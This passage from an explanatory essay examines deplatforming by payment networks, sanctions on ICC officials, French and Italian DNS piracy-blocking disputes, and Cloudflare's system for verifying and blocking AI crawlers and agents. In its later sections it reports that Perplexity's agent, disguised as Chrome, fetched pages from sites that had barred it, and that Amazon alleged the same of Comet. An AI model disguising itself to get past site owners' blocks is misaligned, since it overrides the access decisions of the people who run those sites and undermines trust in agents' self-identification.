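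The players' counter-campaign was far larger than Collective Shout's original campaign but achieved much less, probably because the players had less to threaten the card networks with. Collective Shout could associate Visa and Mastercard with rape and child abuse, and perhaps with a lawsuit like Fleites's. The players could express anger, but most of them would go on paying with the same cards.

### The US order on fair banking

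On 7 August 2025, while that dispute was still in the news, President Donald Trump signed an order called *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. The order responded to separate complaints that banks had closed the accounts of conservatives, gun businesses and cryptocurrency firms. Trump said large banks had turned him away too.

The order targets "politicized or unlawful debanking", in which a financial company restricts a customer because of political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the company disfavours for political reasons. It directed bank regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance within 180 days, to look for banks that had engaged in such debanking, and to take action against them. Maria Vullo had cited reputation risk in her letter about the NRA, and FDIC staff had relied on it during Operation Choke Point.

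The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already stopped examining them for reputation risk in March 2025, and the Federal Reserve followed in June. In October the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule that would forbid their staff to press a bank to close an account over a customer's lawful politics, speech or business. In early findings published that December, the OCC said the nine largest national banks had all made inappropriate distinctions between customers based on their lawful business between 2020 and 2023. The sectors affected included oil, firearms, tobacco and adult entertainment.

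The proposed rule would directly address the kind of informal government pressure behind Choke Point, but it would do less for a game developer. The order instructs the Small Business Administration and the agencies that supervise banks, and it places no specific duty on card networks. Its definition also covers only political reasons, and a network or acquirer can say it refused a game out of concern about illegal content, fraud or its brand. Players campaigned instead for the Fair Access to Banking Act, a bill in Congress that names payment card networks as well as banks.

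The order can also make banks afraid to drop customers they have good reason to drop, because regulators may punish them for closing an account. A bank that suspects a politically connected customer of fraud now has to consider how its supervisor will view the closure.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The US Treasury needs only to add a name to its sanctions list, whereas Collective Shout had to persuade somebody to act. Wilfully violating the sanctions can bring up to 20 years in prison.

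In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions on people who worked on certain cases at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The United States is not a member of the court and disputes its jurisdiction over Americans and Israelis. The first target was the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. By December 2025 the list included eight of the court's judges and three prosecutors.

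The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account, that Khan had moved to the Swiss provider Proton Mail, and that British banks had frozen his accounts. Many European politicians and newspapers took the email story as proof that Washington could disable a public institution.

Microsoft said that it had at no point ceased or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in contact with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". The AP had not alleged that Microsoft cut off the court, and Microsoft confirmed that Khan had lost the service. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court's staff disabled his account, and what Microsoft had told the court would happen if the account stayed active.

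The sanctions affected much more than the individuals' email. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the US sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that companies such as Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled a hotel booking in France a few hours after he made it. He could not use most payment cards, because European banks issue them on American networks. He compared his life to the 1990s. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, also lost her credit cards.

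Some of this went further than American law requires. A European bank with no American business has no general duty to obey the US list, yet Guillou said that European banks had also closed sanctioned officials' accounts. They presumably feared losing access to dollars or American suppliers. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign sanctions it lists, and Guillou asked the EU to apply it to the sanctions on the court's officials.

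No company is known to have gone to court to keep serving a sanctioned ICC official. Visa and Mastercard had cited legal uncertainty when they dropped WikiLeaks, which was never on the sanctions list. The law was clear for the ICC officials, and switching to another American supplier would not have helped them because the prohibition covered every American supplier. In response, the ICC confirmed in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German package.

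### Italy fines Cloudflare

Italy's dispute with Cloudflare began over pirated football streams. Under a 2023 law, rights holders report the domain names and IP addresses of illegal streams to Piracy Shield, a platform run by the communications regulator, AGCOM. Internet companies then have 30 minutes to block the reported names and addresses. AGCOM ordered Cloudflare to apply the blocks in its public DNS resolver, 1.1.1.1, which people can use instead of their internet provider's. Cloudflare refused, and AGCOM fined it €14 million in January 2026.

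Prince replied that Cloudflare was considering withdrawing its free services from Italy, removing its servers from Italian cities and ending its free protection of the Milan-Cortina Winter Olympics. "Play stupid games, win stupid prizes," he wrote, according to *Cloudflare defies Italy’s Piracy Shield, won’t block websites on 1.1.1.1 DNS*. After years of arguing that a company like his should not use its position to punish people, he was proposing a cut-off as a bargaining tool, which would have affected Italian users who had no part in the dispute.

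Cloudflare's stronger arguments were that rights holders pick the targets, that the deadline leaves no time to check them, and that one IP address can serve thousands of unrelated sites. In October 2024, Piracy Shield blocked part of Google Drive across Italy for several hours. AGCOM commissioner Elisa Giomi voted against the fine, and Everyeye.it's *Non è vero che non sbaglia* reported her view that Piracy Shield does make mistakes.

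On 17 July 2026, the regional administrative court in Rome rejected Cloudflare's challenges to both Piracy Shield and the fine. Cloudflare called the ruling deeply disappointing and said it would appeal. In a statement printed in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*, it argued that the system breaches EU law and lets private parties block lawful material without real oversight. Serie B, Italy's second football division, was pleased with the outcome. Cundò (2026), in *Piracy Shield, il TAR Lazio conferma la legittimità del sistema*, presented the rulings as strengthening protection for the rights of professional football.

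The system has grown quickly. At the time of the fine, AGCOM counted over 65,000 domain names and about 14,000 IP addresses blocked in two years. By October 2026 the totals had passed 121,000 and 20,000, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). If both counts used the same method, the monthly rate of domain blocks had more than doubled. These figures measure how much rights holders use the system, not whether fewer people watch pirated matches. The increase could even mean that pirates are registering new names faster.

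### How French blocking orders reached the resolvers

In 2023 the broadcaster Canal+ obtained court orders requiring French internet providers to block more than 100 pirate sports sites. The providers blocked the sites in their own DNS resolvers, so viewers could get around the block by switching to a public resolver. A year later Canal+ persuaded a court to extend the order to the public resolvers run by Google, Cloudflare and Cisco. Cisco responded by withdrawing its resolver, OpenDNS, from France, as TorrentFreak's *OpenDNS Suspends Service in France Due to Canal+ Piracy Blocking Order* reported.

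Blocking orders against DNS resolvers continued to spread in 2026. Techdirt's *France Keeps Breaking the Internet to Stop Piracy* (2026) reported that the Paris appeal court rejected five appeals by resolver operators in March. In April the lower court ordered DNS4EU, an EU-funded alternative to American resolvers, to block 37 domains that carried motor racing. In May the broadcaster beIN Sports obtained an order over women's tennis against Google, Quad9, and DNS4EU's operator, Whalebone.

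Quad9, a Swiss non-profit foundation, runs a free resolver that does not look up the names of malware and phishing sites, and it keeps no records of who its users are. When Canal+ first took it to court, Quad9 said it had to comply because a treaty, the Lugano Convention, lets French judgments take effect in Switzerland. By 2026 it had changed its mind, and it blocked none of the tennis domains.

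BeIN had asked in May for a penalty of €2,000 a day for each domain that Quad9 failed to block. The court declined because nothing yet suggested that Quad9 meant to resist. Van der Sar, in *DNS Resolver Quad9 Rejects French Piracy Blocks*, reported that beIN then asked for €10,000 a day per domain. By then the list had grown from six domains to 58, so the penalty could total €580,000 a day.

On 21 October 2026 the court set the penalty at €1,000 a day in total. The penalty would run until the order expired at the end of the tennis season, on 14 November, so Quad9 could owe at most about €24,000. On 22 October Quad9 announced that it would leave France.

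The companies that received French orders had by then tried four different responses.

| Company | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Blocked listed domains in its resolver for users in France | BeIN sought no penalty in May |
| Cloudflare | Blocked pirate sites through its reverse proxy, never in its resolver | The court refused Canal+ and beIN the penalties they wanted |
| Cisco | Withdrew OpenDNS in June 2024 | French users lost the service |
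| Quad9 | Blocked nothing, then withdrew | €1,000 a day, and French users lost the service |

Cloudflare fared best. In September, the court rejected Canal+'s request for €50,000 per site per day, partly on the basis of Canal+'s own statistics. Slashdot's *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties In France* (2026) relayed figures from Cloudflare's transparency reports, which show that the company's proxy blocked 662 domains for visitors in France in the first half of 2025 and 1,238 in the second. Blocking through the proxy fits the policy that Prince and Starzak set out in 2022, under which Cloudflare obeys local court orders for its security services and generally fights them for DNS. Quad9 can't offer the same solution because it has no proxy, and even Cloudflare can block a pirate site this way only if the site uses its proxy.

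### Why a DNS block will not stay in one country

A court in Paris can only decide what people in France may see. To comply exactly with its order, the operator of a DNS resolver has to know which queries come from France, but the queries don't contain that information.

The resolver can look up the IP address a query comes from in a commercial database that estimates where the address is, a method called geoIP. The database may be out of date, because companies buy and sell addresses and mobile networks cross borders. Even when it locates the address correctly, the user may be somewhere else. A company may send all its offices' queries through a single country, and a VPN relays its users' traffic through its own servers. In *Quad9 Exits France as Expired Piracy Order Lingers at Google and ISPs*, Van der Sar gave the example of someone in Kenya who appears to be in France when using a French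 VPN server, and a French user who appears to be in Finland when connected to Helsinki.

The resolver therefore blocks some people outside France and misses some people inside it. It also can't block only the offending stream, so it blocks everything else under the same domain name too. The Internet Society's *Mandated DNS Blocking* (2025) explains that a browser sends the resolver only the domain name, then requests the particular page or video from the web server.

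The alternative is to block the name for everybody. Quad9 could easily do this by adding the pirate sites to its existing worldwide list of malicious domains. Quad9 acknowledges in *Farewell, France* that this would satisfy the court. The foundation refused because doing so would apply a French decision to the whole world for the benefit of one company, and any other country could then demand the same.

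Quad9 had learned from a case in Germany that blocking a site in only one country was risky. Sony Music took it to court there in 2021, and Quad9 tried to block the site only for users with German IP addresses. Sony got round the block with a VPN, and the court agreed with Sony that Quad9 had not complied. Under threat of a fine, Quad9 blocked the site globally until it won on appeal in December 2023.

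### Was it impossible or unacceptable?

In October Quad9 called compliance "technically unfeasible", but its statement on the day it left was more candid. Quad9 said it would use a geoIP database to identify French users and refuse them all service. It acknowledged that it could use the same database to hide 58 names from them, but said this would concede that a resolver is a proper tool for blocking content.

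Quad9's main objection to blocking was one of principle. The French court required only reasonable efforts, and it had accepted that Cloudflare and several VPN companies had made them after they blocked only some of the listed domains. Van der Sar noted in *DNS Resolver Quad9 Will Leave France After Court Orders Piracy Blocking Penalty* that the judges used Quad9's own statements against it, since it had openly chosen to do nothing. A rough geoIP block would very likely have satisfied them. Quad9's experience in Germany gave it a reason to doubt this, but the German court applied a different standard.

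A small foundation like Quad9 can survive paying €24,000, but it faced about 20 other French cases. If each led to a penalty of €1,000 a day, Quad9 would owe around €600,000 a month, which Google could easily pay. The Internet Society had warned that smaller and non-profit operators might have to leave markets where larger ones could afford the staff to handle each country's orders. If that is right, blocking orders push people towards the few giant resolvers, even though Europe paid for DNS4EU to reduce its dependence on them.

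Quad9 stopped serving France on 24 November at 9 a.m. Paris time. It chose that hour so that people who had missed the news could get help during the working day. It now refuses queries from French addresses and returns an error code that means "Prohibited". Browsers don't display the code, so for most affected users the internet stopped working until they changed a setting. Musset (2026) wrote in *Piratage : Cloudflare dénonce une menace pour l'Internet ouvert* that Quad9's French users included public offices, hospitals and schools.

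The tennis order had expired ten days earlier. Blocking the listed domains would have affected only people who tried to visit them, whereas leaving affected every French user. Van der Sar put this to the foundation, and its general manager, John Todd, replied that Quad9 did not want to be "complicit in building the tools of censorship". That position is coherent, but the consequences fell on French users, who had asked for neither the block nor the protest against it.

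In *Quad9’s withdrawal from France* (2026), Cloudflare called the departure "a canary in the coal mine". Cloudflare has an interest in the outcome, because an appeal court or a new judge could still decide that blocking through the proxy is not enough.

### The case for blocking

Rights holders have a stronger case than their opponents usually admit. A broadcaster pays for a live match that loses most of its value when it ends. A complaint to the host may take days, and many hosts ignore complaints. TorrentFreak examined the full tennis list, which had reached 118 domains, and found that 74 of them pointed to two addresses in Hong Kong. Quad9 told beIN to deal with piracy "at the source", but that is not much help if the host doesn't respond.

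Canal+ also had a good reason to pursue resolvers. If internet providers must block a site but public resolvers need not, anyone can get around the block in a minute, and the court's first order becomes pointless. But the same reasoning could extend to any service that gets around a block, and it was next applied to VPN companies. A French law of July 2026 brings France closer to the Italian system by letting rights holders add new domains automatically during a match, with the regulator, Arcom, checking them afterwards.

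Critics say the blocks don't work. The i2Coalition's *DNS at Risk* (2025), from an association of internet infrastructure companies, argues that they disrupt "convenience, not availability", because viewers can change resolver or use a VPN. This is true of determined viewers, but casual ones may give up or pay to watch legally, much as casual readers of Kiwi Farms were more likely to leave than its core members. The blocks hardly inconvenienced the pirates. When TorrentFreak checked again in November, the 74 domains had moved together to two new addresses and were otherwise unchanged.

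A fairer complaint is that the lists are badly kept. Google was blocking 91 of the 118 domains on 28 October but only 22 by 23 November, so most of its blocks ended after the order expired. But its list still included all six domains from the original order. TorrentFreak had registered one of them, ap-live.top, a month earlier, after the name lapsed, to see what would happen. Arcom did not answer when TorrentFreak asked how a new owner could get a domain removed.

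The method also seems to be spreading beyond sport. On 15 July 2026 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, dismissed Cloudflare's challenge to an Arcom order that required it to block EU-sanctioned Russian news outlets for French users of its resolver. According to EU DisinfoLab (2026), the ruling establishes that authorities can enforce those sanctions against infrastructure companies through open-ended blocking orders. The ruling confirms Quad9's prediction that a tool built for one purpose would soon be used for another, though many people will approve of this use.

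Judges have sometimes restrained the process. They cut beIN's demand against Quad9 by more than 99%, and *Pirate sportif* (Rees, 2026) described a long series of successes for broadcasters followed by a run of defeats in the autumn. Unlike a developer whose game disappeared from itch.io, the companies could also read the reasons, argue back and appeal.

### Why companies fight judges and obey campaigners

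Prince had said for years that courts and legislators should make decisions about content. It therefore seems strange that Cloudflare and its peers resisted courts for so long, when Visa and Mastercard had given in to a newspaper column in six days.

Part of the explanation is that companies can contest an order in court. Cisco pulled OpenDNS out of Belgium in April 2025 when a court threatened it with fines of €100,000 a day, and the court suspended the requirement that July while it considered the case. In September 2026 the court upheld a revised order, and Van der Sar reported in *Court Upholds Belgian Pirate DNS Blocking Order, OpenDNS Exit Looms* that Cisco would suspend the service again and appeal. A company that defies a judge in this way risks a fine it can estimate in advance. It has no way to appeal against front-page coverage, and violating sanctions can lead to prison.

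How much the company has to give up seems to matter more. Visa lost one merchant when it left Pornhub, and Microsoft lost one user. The resolver operators had to change how their product worked for everyone and accept that any country could ask for more. Cloudflare's conduct in France is the best evidence, because it involves a single company under a single legal system. Cloudflare blocked well over a thousand domains at its proxy, where each block affected one customer's site, but none in its resolver.

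## The same power over AI crawlers and agents, 2025–2026

Cloudflare can also block AI programs with the proxy it uses to block pirate sites in France. Some of these programs are agents, and others are crawlers, which copy pages in bulk to build a search index or train an AI model. Cloudflare calls both kinds "bots", and since July 2025 it has been setting rules for which ones may access websites.

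In 2022 Cloudflare wrote that it should not have the power to drop security customers over their content, but it has been much more comfortable with its power over bots. In July 2026, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* noted that more than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare and called the loss of trusted status across all of them "a deterrent with teeth".

### How Cloudflare decides which agents get in

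An agent first has to show who runs it. A bot's name is easy to fake, so Cloudflare encourages operators to use Web Bot Auth, a method of signing each request. The operator creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. The agent uses the secret key to sign a short text that includes the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. A copied signature won't work at a different site or after it expires. Cloudflare fetches the public key and checks the signature on its own network before the request reaches the site, so the site's owner doesn't have to do anything.

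A valid signature proves only that the request came from whoever holds the key. To get Verified status, an operator has to apply and meet two conditions, which Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets out:

- **Honest identification.** The bot must identify itself reliably, through Web Bot Auth or an older method such as a published list of IP addresses.
- **No abuse.** It must keep its requests to a reasonable rate and must not attack sites or evade their owners' wishes. It must also obey robots.txt, a public file in which a site tells bots which pages to avoid.

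Lee and Becker also wrote that bots which reproduce content in full cannot be Verified, so there is at least one further condition. A bot could be honest and obey every robots.txt file and still break this rule. Archives save whole pages, so the rule is also hard to reconcile with Cloudflare's own documentation, which gives the Internet Archive as an example of a Verified archiver.

Cloudflare then classifies the bot by what it does, using eleven classes. A bot can belong to several. The Search, Training and Agent classes have simple controls that every customer can use. The Agent class covers programs that fetch a page for a chatbot's user and programs that operate a browser. Checkout has a separate class, Transact.

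The site owner's setting then applies. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, the owner can allow agents, block them everywhere or block them only on pages with ads, which Cloudflare detects automatically. Allowing a class of bots admits its Verified bots, but unverified bots remain blocked by default. Until July 2026, Verified status was enough to get a bot in by default. Now its class must also be allowed.

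If the owner of a new domain chooses nothing, Cloudflare's default applies. Under the plan for 15 September 2026, Search bots may open any page, but Agent and Training bots may not open pages with ads. Lee and Becker reasoned that an ad suggests the owner wants a person to see the page.

### Three ways to shut out an agent

Cloudflare can use this system against an agent in three ways, which differ in how many agents they affect and how easily a site owner can undo them.

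| What Cloudflare does | Who loses access | Where | What a site owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes an agent from the Verified list | That agent and everyone who uses it | Every site that relies on the list | Write a rule that admits it |
| Puts an agent in a different class | That agent and everyone who uses it | Sites that block the new class | Allow the class, or write a rule |
| Changes the default for a class | Every agent in the class | In 2026, new domains | Change one setting |

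Suppose a small company runs a Verified shopping agent, and a customer asks it to find the cheapest two-person tent. The agent checks 50 shops. If shops use Cloudflare about as often as other sites do, 10 of them use it. One of those blocks all agents, one has a rule admitting this agent by name, and the other eight use Cloudflare's standard bot protection and allow agents. None of the tent pages has ads, so the agent can read prices at 49 shops.

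Cloudflare then finds that the agent keeps sending requests after shops have told it to slow down, and removes its Verified status. Cloudflare can still identify the agent by its signature, but now treats it as an unverified bot. The agent loses access to eight shops at once, although none of those shops made a decision about it. The customer gets an answer based on 41 shops and probably never learns that one of the missing eight had the cheapest tent.

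The company could slow its agent down and apply again. It could also ask each of the eight shops to write an exception for the agent. This is easiest for shops that pay for Cloudflare's Enterprise Bot Management, because they can look up the agent in Cloudflare's bot database, BotBase, and copy its identifier into their security rules, whereas the controls available on every plan apply to whole classes of bots. In the meantime, the company might turn to a form of displacement, either sending its requests through another firm's Verified service or running the agent inside the customer's own browser, where it is harder to distinguish from a person.

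Reclassification can be subtler. Cloudflare reserves the right to change a bot's category if the bot's behaviour or public documentation differs from what its operator declared. If Cloudflare decided that the tent agent was also building a price database, it could add the Data Collection class, which includes price scraping. The agent would stay Verified but lose access to any shop that blocks scrapers.

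Cloudflare's *Say it once* describes a feature, Bot Preference Sync, that writes a site's robots.txt from the owner's settings and periodically updates the list of bots in it. If an agent moved into a class that a shop blocks, its name could therefore appear in the shop's robots.txt without the owner adding it. An agent that ignored the new line would break the second condition for Verified status and could lose that status too.

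### Blocking AI crawlers by default, July 2025

Cloudflare first changed its default on 1 July 2025, when it began asking the owners of new domains whether to allow AI crawlers and blocking the crawlers unless the owner said yes. Cloudflare argued that search engines had copied pages in exchange for sending visitors, but AI companies took the content without sending any.

Publishers wanted the blocking, and Condé Nast and Gannett were among those that endorsed the announcement. No government seems to have asked for it. Cloudflare also stood to gain, since on the same day it launched Pay Per Crawl, a marketplace where AI companies could pay sites for access. The marketplace depended on the blocking, because an AI company has no reason to pay a site that admits its crawler for free.

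The change applied to crawlers that collect training data, but not to most agents or to Googlebot, which gathers pages for both Google's search index and its AI products. Cloudflare later wrote that publishers "cannot afford" to block Googlebot, because they would disappear from Google's results.

### Perplexity loses its Verified status, August 2025

A month later Cloudflare removed Perplexity, an AI search company. Customers had complained that Perplexity was still reading their sites after they had blocked its crawlers. To test this, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had listed and barred all bots from them in robots.txt. When it asked Perplexity about the sites, it got detailed answers.

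Cloudflare concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, a second program disguised as Chrome on a Mac fetched the page. It estimated that this program made 3 to 6 million requests a day. Cloudflare took Perplexity off the Verified list because this behaviour was "incompatible" with site owners' preferences, and added rules to block the program.

A Perplexity spokesman dismissed the accusation as a "sales pitch". In a longer reply, the company argued that an assistant is not a crawler when it fetches a page because a user has just asked about it, since it isn't storing the page for training. Perplexity also said that most of the disguised requests came from customers of Browserbase, a firm that rents out browsers for AI programs, and that Perplexity itself made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase.

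Perplexity had a point about the difference between crawlers and assistants. Every fetch in Cloudflare's test followed a user's question, although that user worked for Cloudflare. The following year, Cloudflare classed user-directed fetching separately from Training. If Perplexity was right about Browserbase, the estimate of millions of requests was also far too high. But neither argument explains how Perplexity could describe sites that had barred all bots, or why a legitimate assistant would need to look like Chrome after a site had turned it away.

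The episode went better than most of Cloudflare's website cut-offs. Cloudflare named a rule and published its evidence, and Perplexity could dispute both. Perplexity also stayed in business, since it could still reach most of the web and Cloudflare's customers could choose to allow it. It is unclear whether Perplexity ever regained its verified status. In July 2026, Cloudflare's documentation still gave Perplexity-User as an example of a Verified AI assistant, but that list may have been out of date.

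### Cloudflare threatens Googlebot, then makes room for it

Cloudflare's July 2026 plan was more ambitious: it would judge each crawler by everything it did. From 15 September, a site that blocked Training bots would also block Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot unless the owner opted out. Lee and Becker wanted companies to run separate crawlers for separate purposes. They objected that existing search companies had an unfair advantage because a small site had to choose between letting AI train on its pages and risking its place in search results.

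This threat was aimed at Google, Apple and Microsoft but would have hurt Cloudflare's own customers first. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 17% of Cloudflare's sites blocked AI training, while under 1% blocked search. If Cloudflare serves a fifth of all domains, the rule could have blocked Googlebot from roughly 3% of them, mostly sites whose owners wanted to stay in Google's search results.

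On 15 September Cloudflare introduced a milder option, Disallow AI Training. It adds a no-training rule to the site's robots.txt but still admits multi-purpose crawlers that Cloudflare labels Accountable. Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers have that label. Cloudflare converted customers' existing training blocks to this option. Site owners can still choose the full block, which now shuts out Googlebot and the Apple and Microsoft crawlers.

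Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presented this as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. The three companies do not seem to have given up much. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) explained that Google and Apple honour training opt-outs, but Microsoft did not yet support the robots.txt rule. Microsoft aims to support it in early 2027. Until then, Bingbot will ignore the rule on sites that publish it and let the crawler in.

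Under the new option, Cloudflare itself blocks the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. For Google, Apple and Microsoft, it serves the page and relies on them to keep their promises about how they use it. The advantage that Lee and Becker had called unfair in July therefore survived in a weaker form. Google was too important to site owners for Cloudflare to treat it like Perplexity, much as Amazon and the card companies had treated newspapers more gently than WikiLeaks.

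The new option covers only training, so agents got no similar compromise. The default that keeps agents off pages with ads on new domains appears to have gone ahead as planned. It affects an agent that reads the news for someone far more than one that buys tents, since articles usually carry ads and many shops' product pages don't. Cloudflare hasn't said how many new domains keep the default, so it is unclear how many sites it has reached.

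### Continuous checks, October 2026

On 16 October Cloudflare announced that it would keep checking bots after approving them. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) describes two tests, which check whether a bot obeys robots.txt and whether it slows down after a site returns error code 429 ("Too Many Requests"). Cloudflare will use the results to place each bot in a trust band, a range showing how consistently it has behaved. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, reported that the checks were already running inside the company. Cloudflare plans to publish the bands and later let customers choose the band below which they treat a bot differently, but has set no date.

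A graded score is fairer than a sudden removal. An operator could see its band falling and fix the problem, and site owners who don't mind a bot that sends requests too quickly could keep letting it in. Prince wrote in 2017 that people should be able to know the rules that apply to them, and this system comes closer to that than anything in the website cases.

The tests fit crawlers better than agents, though. A crawler can wait a minute and try again, but an agent has a person waiting. A popular agent may also overload a site just because a thousand people ask about it in the same hour. And companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to agents. Google has said in its documentation for site owners that its tools for fetching pages at a user's request generally ignore the file. Whether Cloudflare puts those tools in a low trust band will be a good test of how evenly it applies the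 rule.

Cloudflare still runs the whole process itself, from taking the measurements and setting the bands to deciding on removals. Its list of reasons for removing a bot includes unpatched security flaws and an AI crawler's failure to respect a site's requested crawl delay, but the list mentions no warning, deadline or appeal.

### Visa, Mastercard and agents that pay

Visa and Mastercard are building their own lists of recognised agents, which would let them stop an agent from paying even after it has gained access to a shop's website.

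Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. An agent must register to use it, and pays with a token that replaces the card number and is tied to that agent and to what the cardholder has agreed to. Visa followed in October 2025 with the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare. An approved agent signs its requests, and the merchant checks the signature against a public key from Visa's directory. The signature also shows whether the agent is browsing or buying. Both schemes build on Web Bot Auth, so a merchant that uses Cloudflare can have Cloudflare check the signatures.

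The schemes give shops a way to tell a customer's agent from a thief's program. Shops have spent years blocking automated checkouts, because thieves use them to test stolen card numbers and touts use them to buy up tickets. The card networks are well placed to run these checks because they already know the cardholders and settle disputes.

But the schemes could also let a network cut people off directly, by cancelling a token or deleting a key, instead of working through acquirers. That might make it easier to work out who had made the decision, though the agent's users would probably see only a failed payment.

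Neither network is known to have removed a lawful agent because of what it buys. An agent without approval can still type a card number into a checkout form, as a browser does when it fills in saved details. The schemes will give the networks real power over agents only if shops or issuing banks start refusing agents that don't use the schemes.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity was also fighting Amazon over whether the law lets a site keep agents out. Amazon had been the host for WikiLeaks and Parler, but here it was protecting its own shopping site. It sued in November 2025 over Comet, Perplexity's browser, which has an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves. It alleged that Perplexity had made Comet look like Google Chrome, according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

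Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising. Both sides could be right. A shop has good reason to know whether a person or a program is using a customer's account. It also loses money if a program goes straight to the cheapest item and ignores the sponsored ones.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken federal and Californian computer crime laws, and barred it from using agents on Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explained that she relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a service that kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put her order on hold while it heard the case.

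On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the browser runs on the user's computer and fetches Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. On this description, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

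The federal law punishes a person who deliberately accesses a computer without permission. The judges decided that the assistant is a tool, not a person, and that sending instructions to a user's browser does not count as accessing Amazon's computers. They therefore found that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of these laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit vacates injunction against Perplexity's AI agents*.

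MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the court refused to change its decision. The court had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws. It did not say that Amazon had to let agents in. A court might also treat an agent differently if it runs in a company's data centre and contacts the shop from there.

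On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Muse users saw a popup saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods.

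The next day, with the case back before the lower court, Amazon filed a new complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon is referring to Perplexity's claim that those servers never contact Amazon's, the ruling may rest on a wrong description of Comet.

The August ruling probably makes the ability to switch off agents' access more valuable. A site that cannot use computer crime law against an agent has to either enforce its contract with the user, which is slow and means threatening its own customers, or block the agent technically. Amazon can build its own block, but most sites would have to get one from a company like Cloudflare.

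### Is Cloudflare a gatekeeper?

Agent Community, which has launched its own verification scheme for agents, complained that Cloudflare is "the validator, the policy engine, and the analytics plane" at once, meaning that it checks who an agent is, helps set the rules and records how the agent behaved. The group thought that manual vetting and minimum traffic requirements made business sense for Cloudflare but also protected it from competitors. A traffic minimum is especially hard on new agents, which can't build up traffic at sites that block them for being unverified. Cloudflare said in July 2026 that it was opening up the application process and making it more transparent.

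Cloudflare has three main replies, and they are not equally good.

It points out that Web Bot Auth is based on an open standard. Any site or rival network can check a signature without asking Cloudflare, so Cloudflare does not own an agent's identity. Several agent companies supported it in Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, including Browserbase, Anchor Browser and the payments company Block, though they had an incentive to be polite because they wanted reliable access to Cloudflare's customers. But an open standard for identity does little about reputation, because a competitor that can confirm who sent a request still can't see, as Cloudflare can, how that agent behaved on a fifth of the world's domains.

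Cloudflare has also proposed a common format for lists of agents, so that anyone can run a registry. It predicted that sites would rely on third-party registries and take their settings with them when they changed provider, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*. That would considerably weaken Cloudflare's control over agents' access, but it is still mostly a prediction, and sites use Cloudflare's list by default. Having many registries might not help much if they all reacted to the same pressure, as The Daily Stormer's registrars did.

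The best counterargument is that site owners decide who visits, and they have an obvious right to. Any owner can change the settings, even on the free plan. Many owners clearly want these controls, and the complaints that led to Perplexity's removal came from customers whose own blocks had failed.

This reply is weak because most people keep whatever setting they are given. Cloudflare presumably knows this, since it put so much effort into choosing defaults. The finding that 17% of sites block AI training doesn't settle the question, because it includes both owners who chose to block it and owners who kept the July 2025 default. Even when an owner chooses to allow agents as a class, Cloudflare decides which agents belong to that class and which are Verified.

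Lee and Becker also admitted that their system might not work beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable". A large company can sign its requests, publish its keys and answer Cloudflare's emails, but a student running an agent at home may not be able to, and a dissident may have good reasons not to be identified.

### How cutting off an agent differs from cutting off a website

As in the website cases, Cloudflare has wide discretion over agents, and the large parties it dealt with did better than the small ones. Agents also depend on chains of suppliers, as 8chan did when Voxility took back BitMitigate's servers. Cloudflare calls a service like Browserbase an intermediary, because many people can use it to send out agents. If an intermediary loses Verified status, all of its users lose access, including those who did nothing wrong. Cloudflare is experimenting with a label on each request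 that would identify the user behind it, so that a site could turn away one user of an intermediary and admit the rest.

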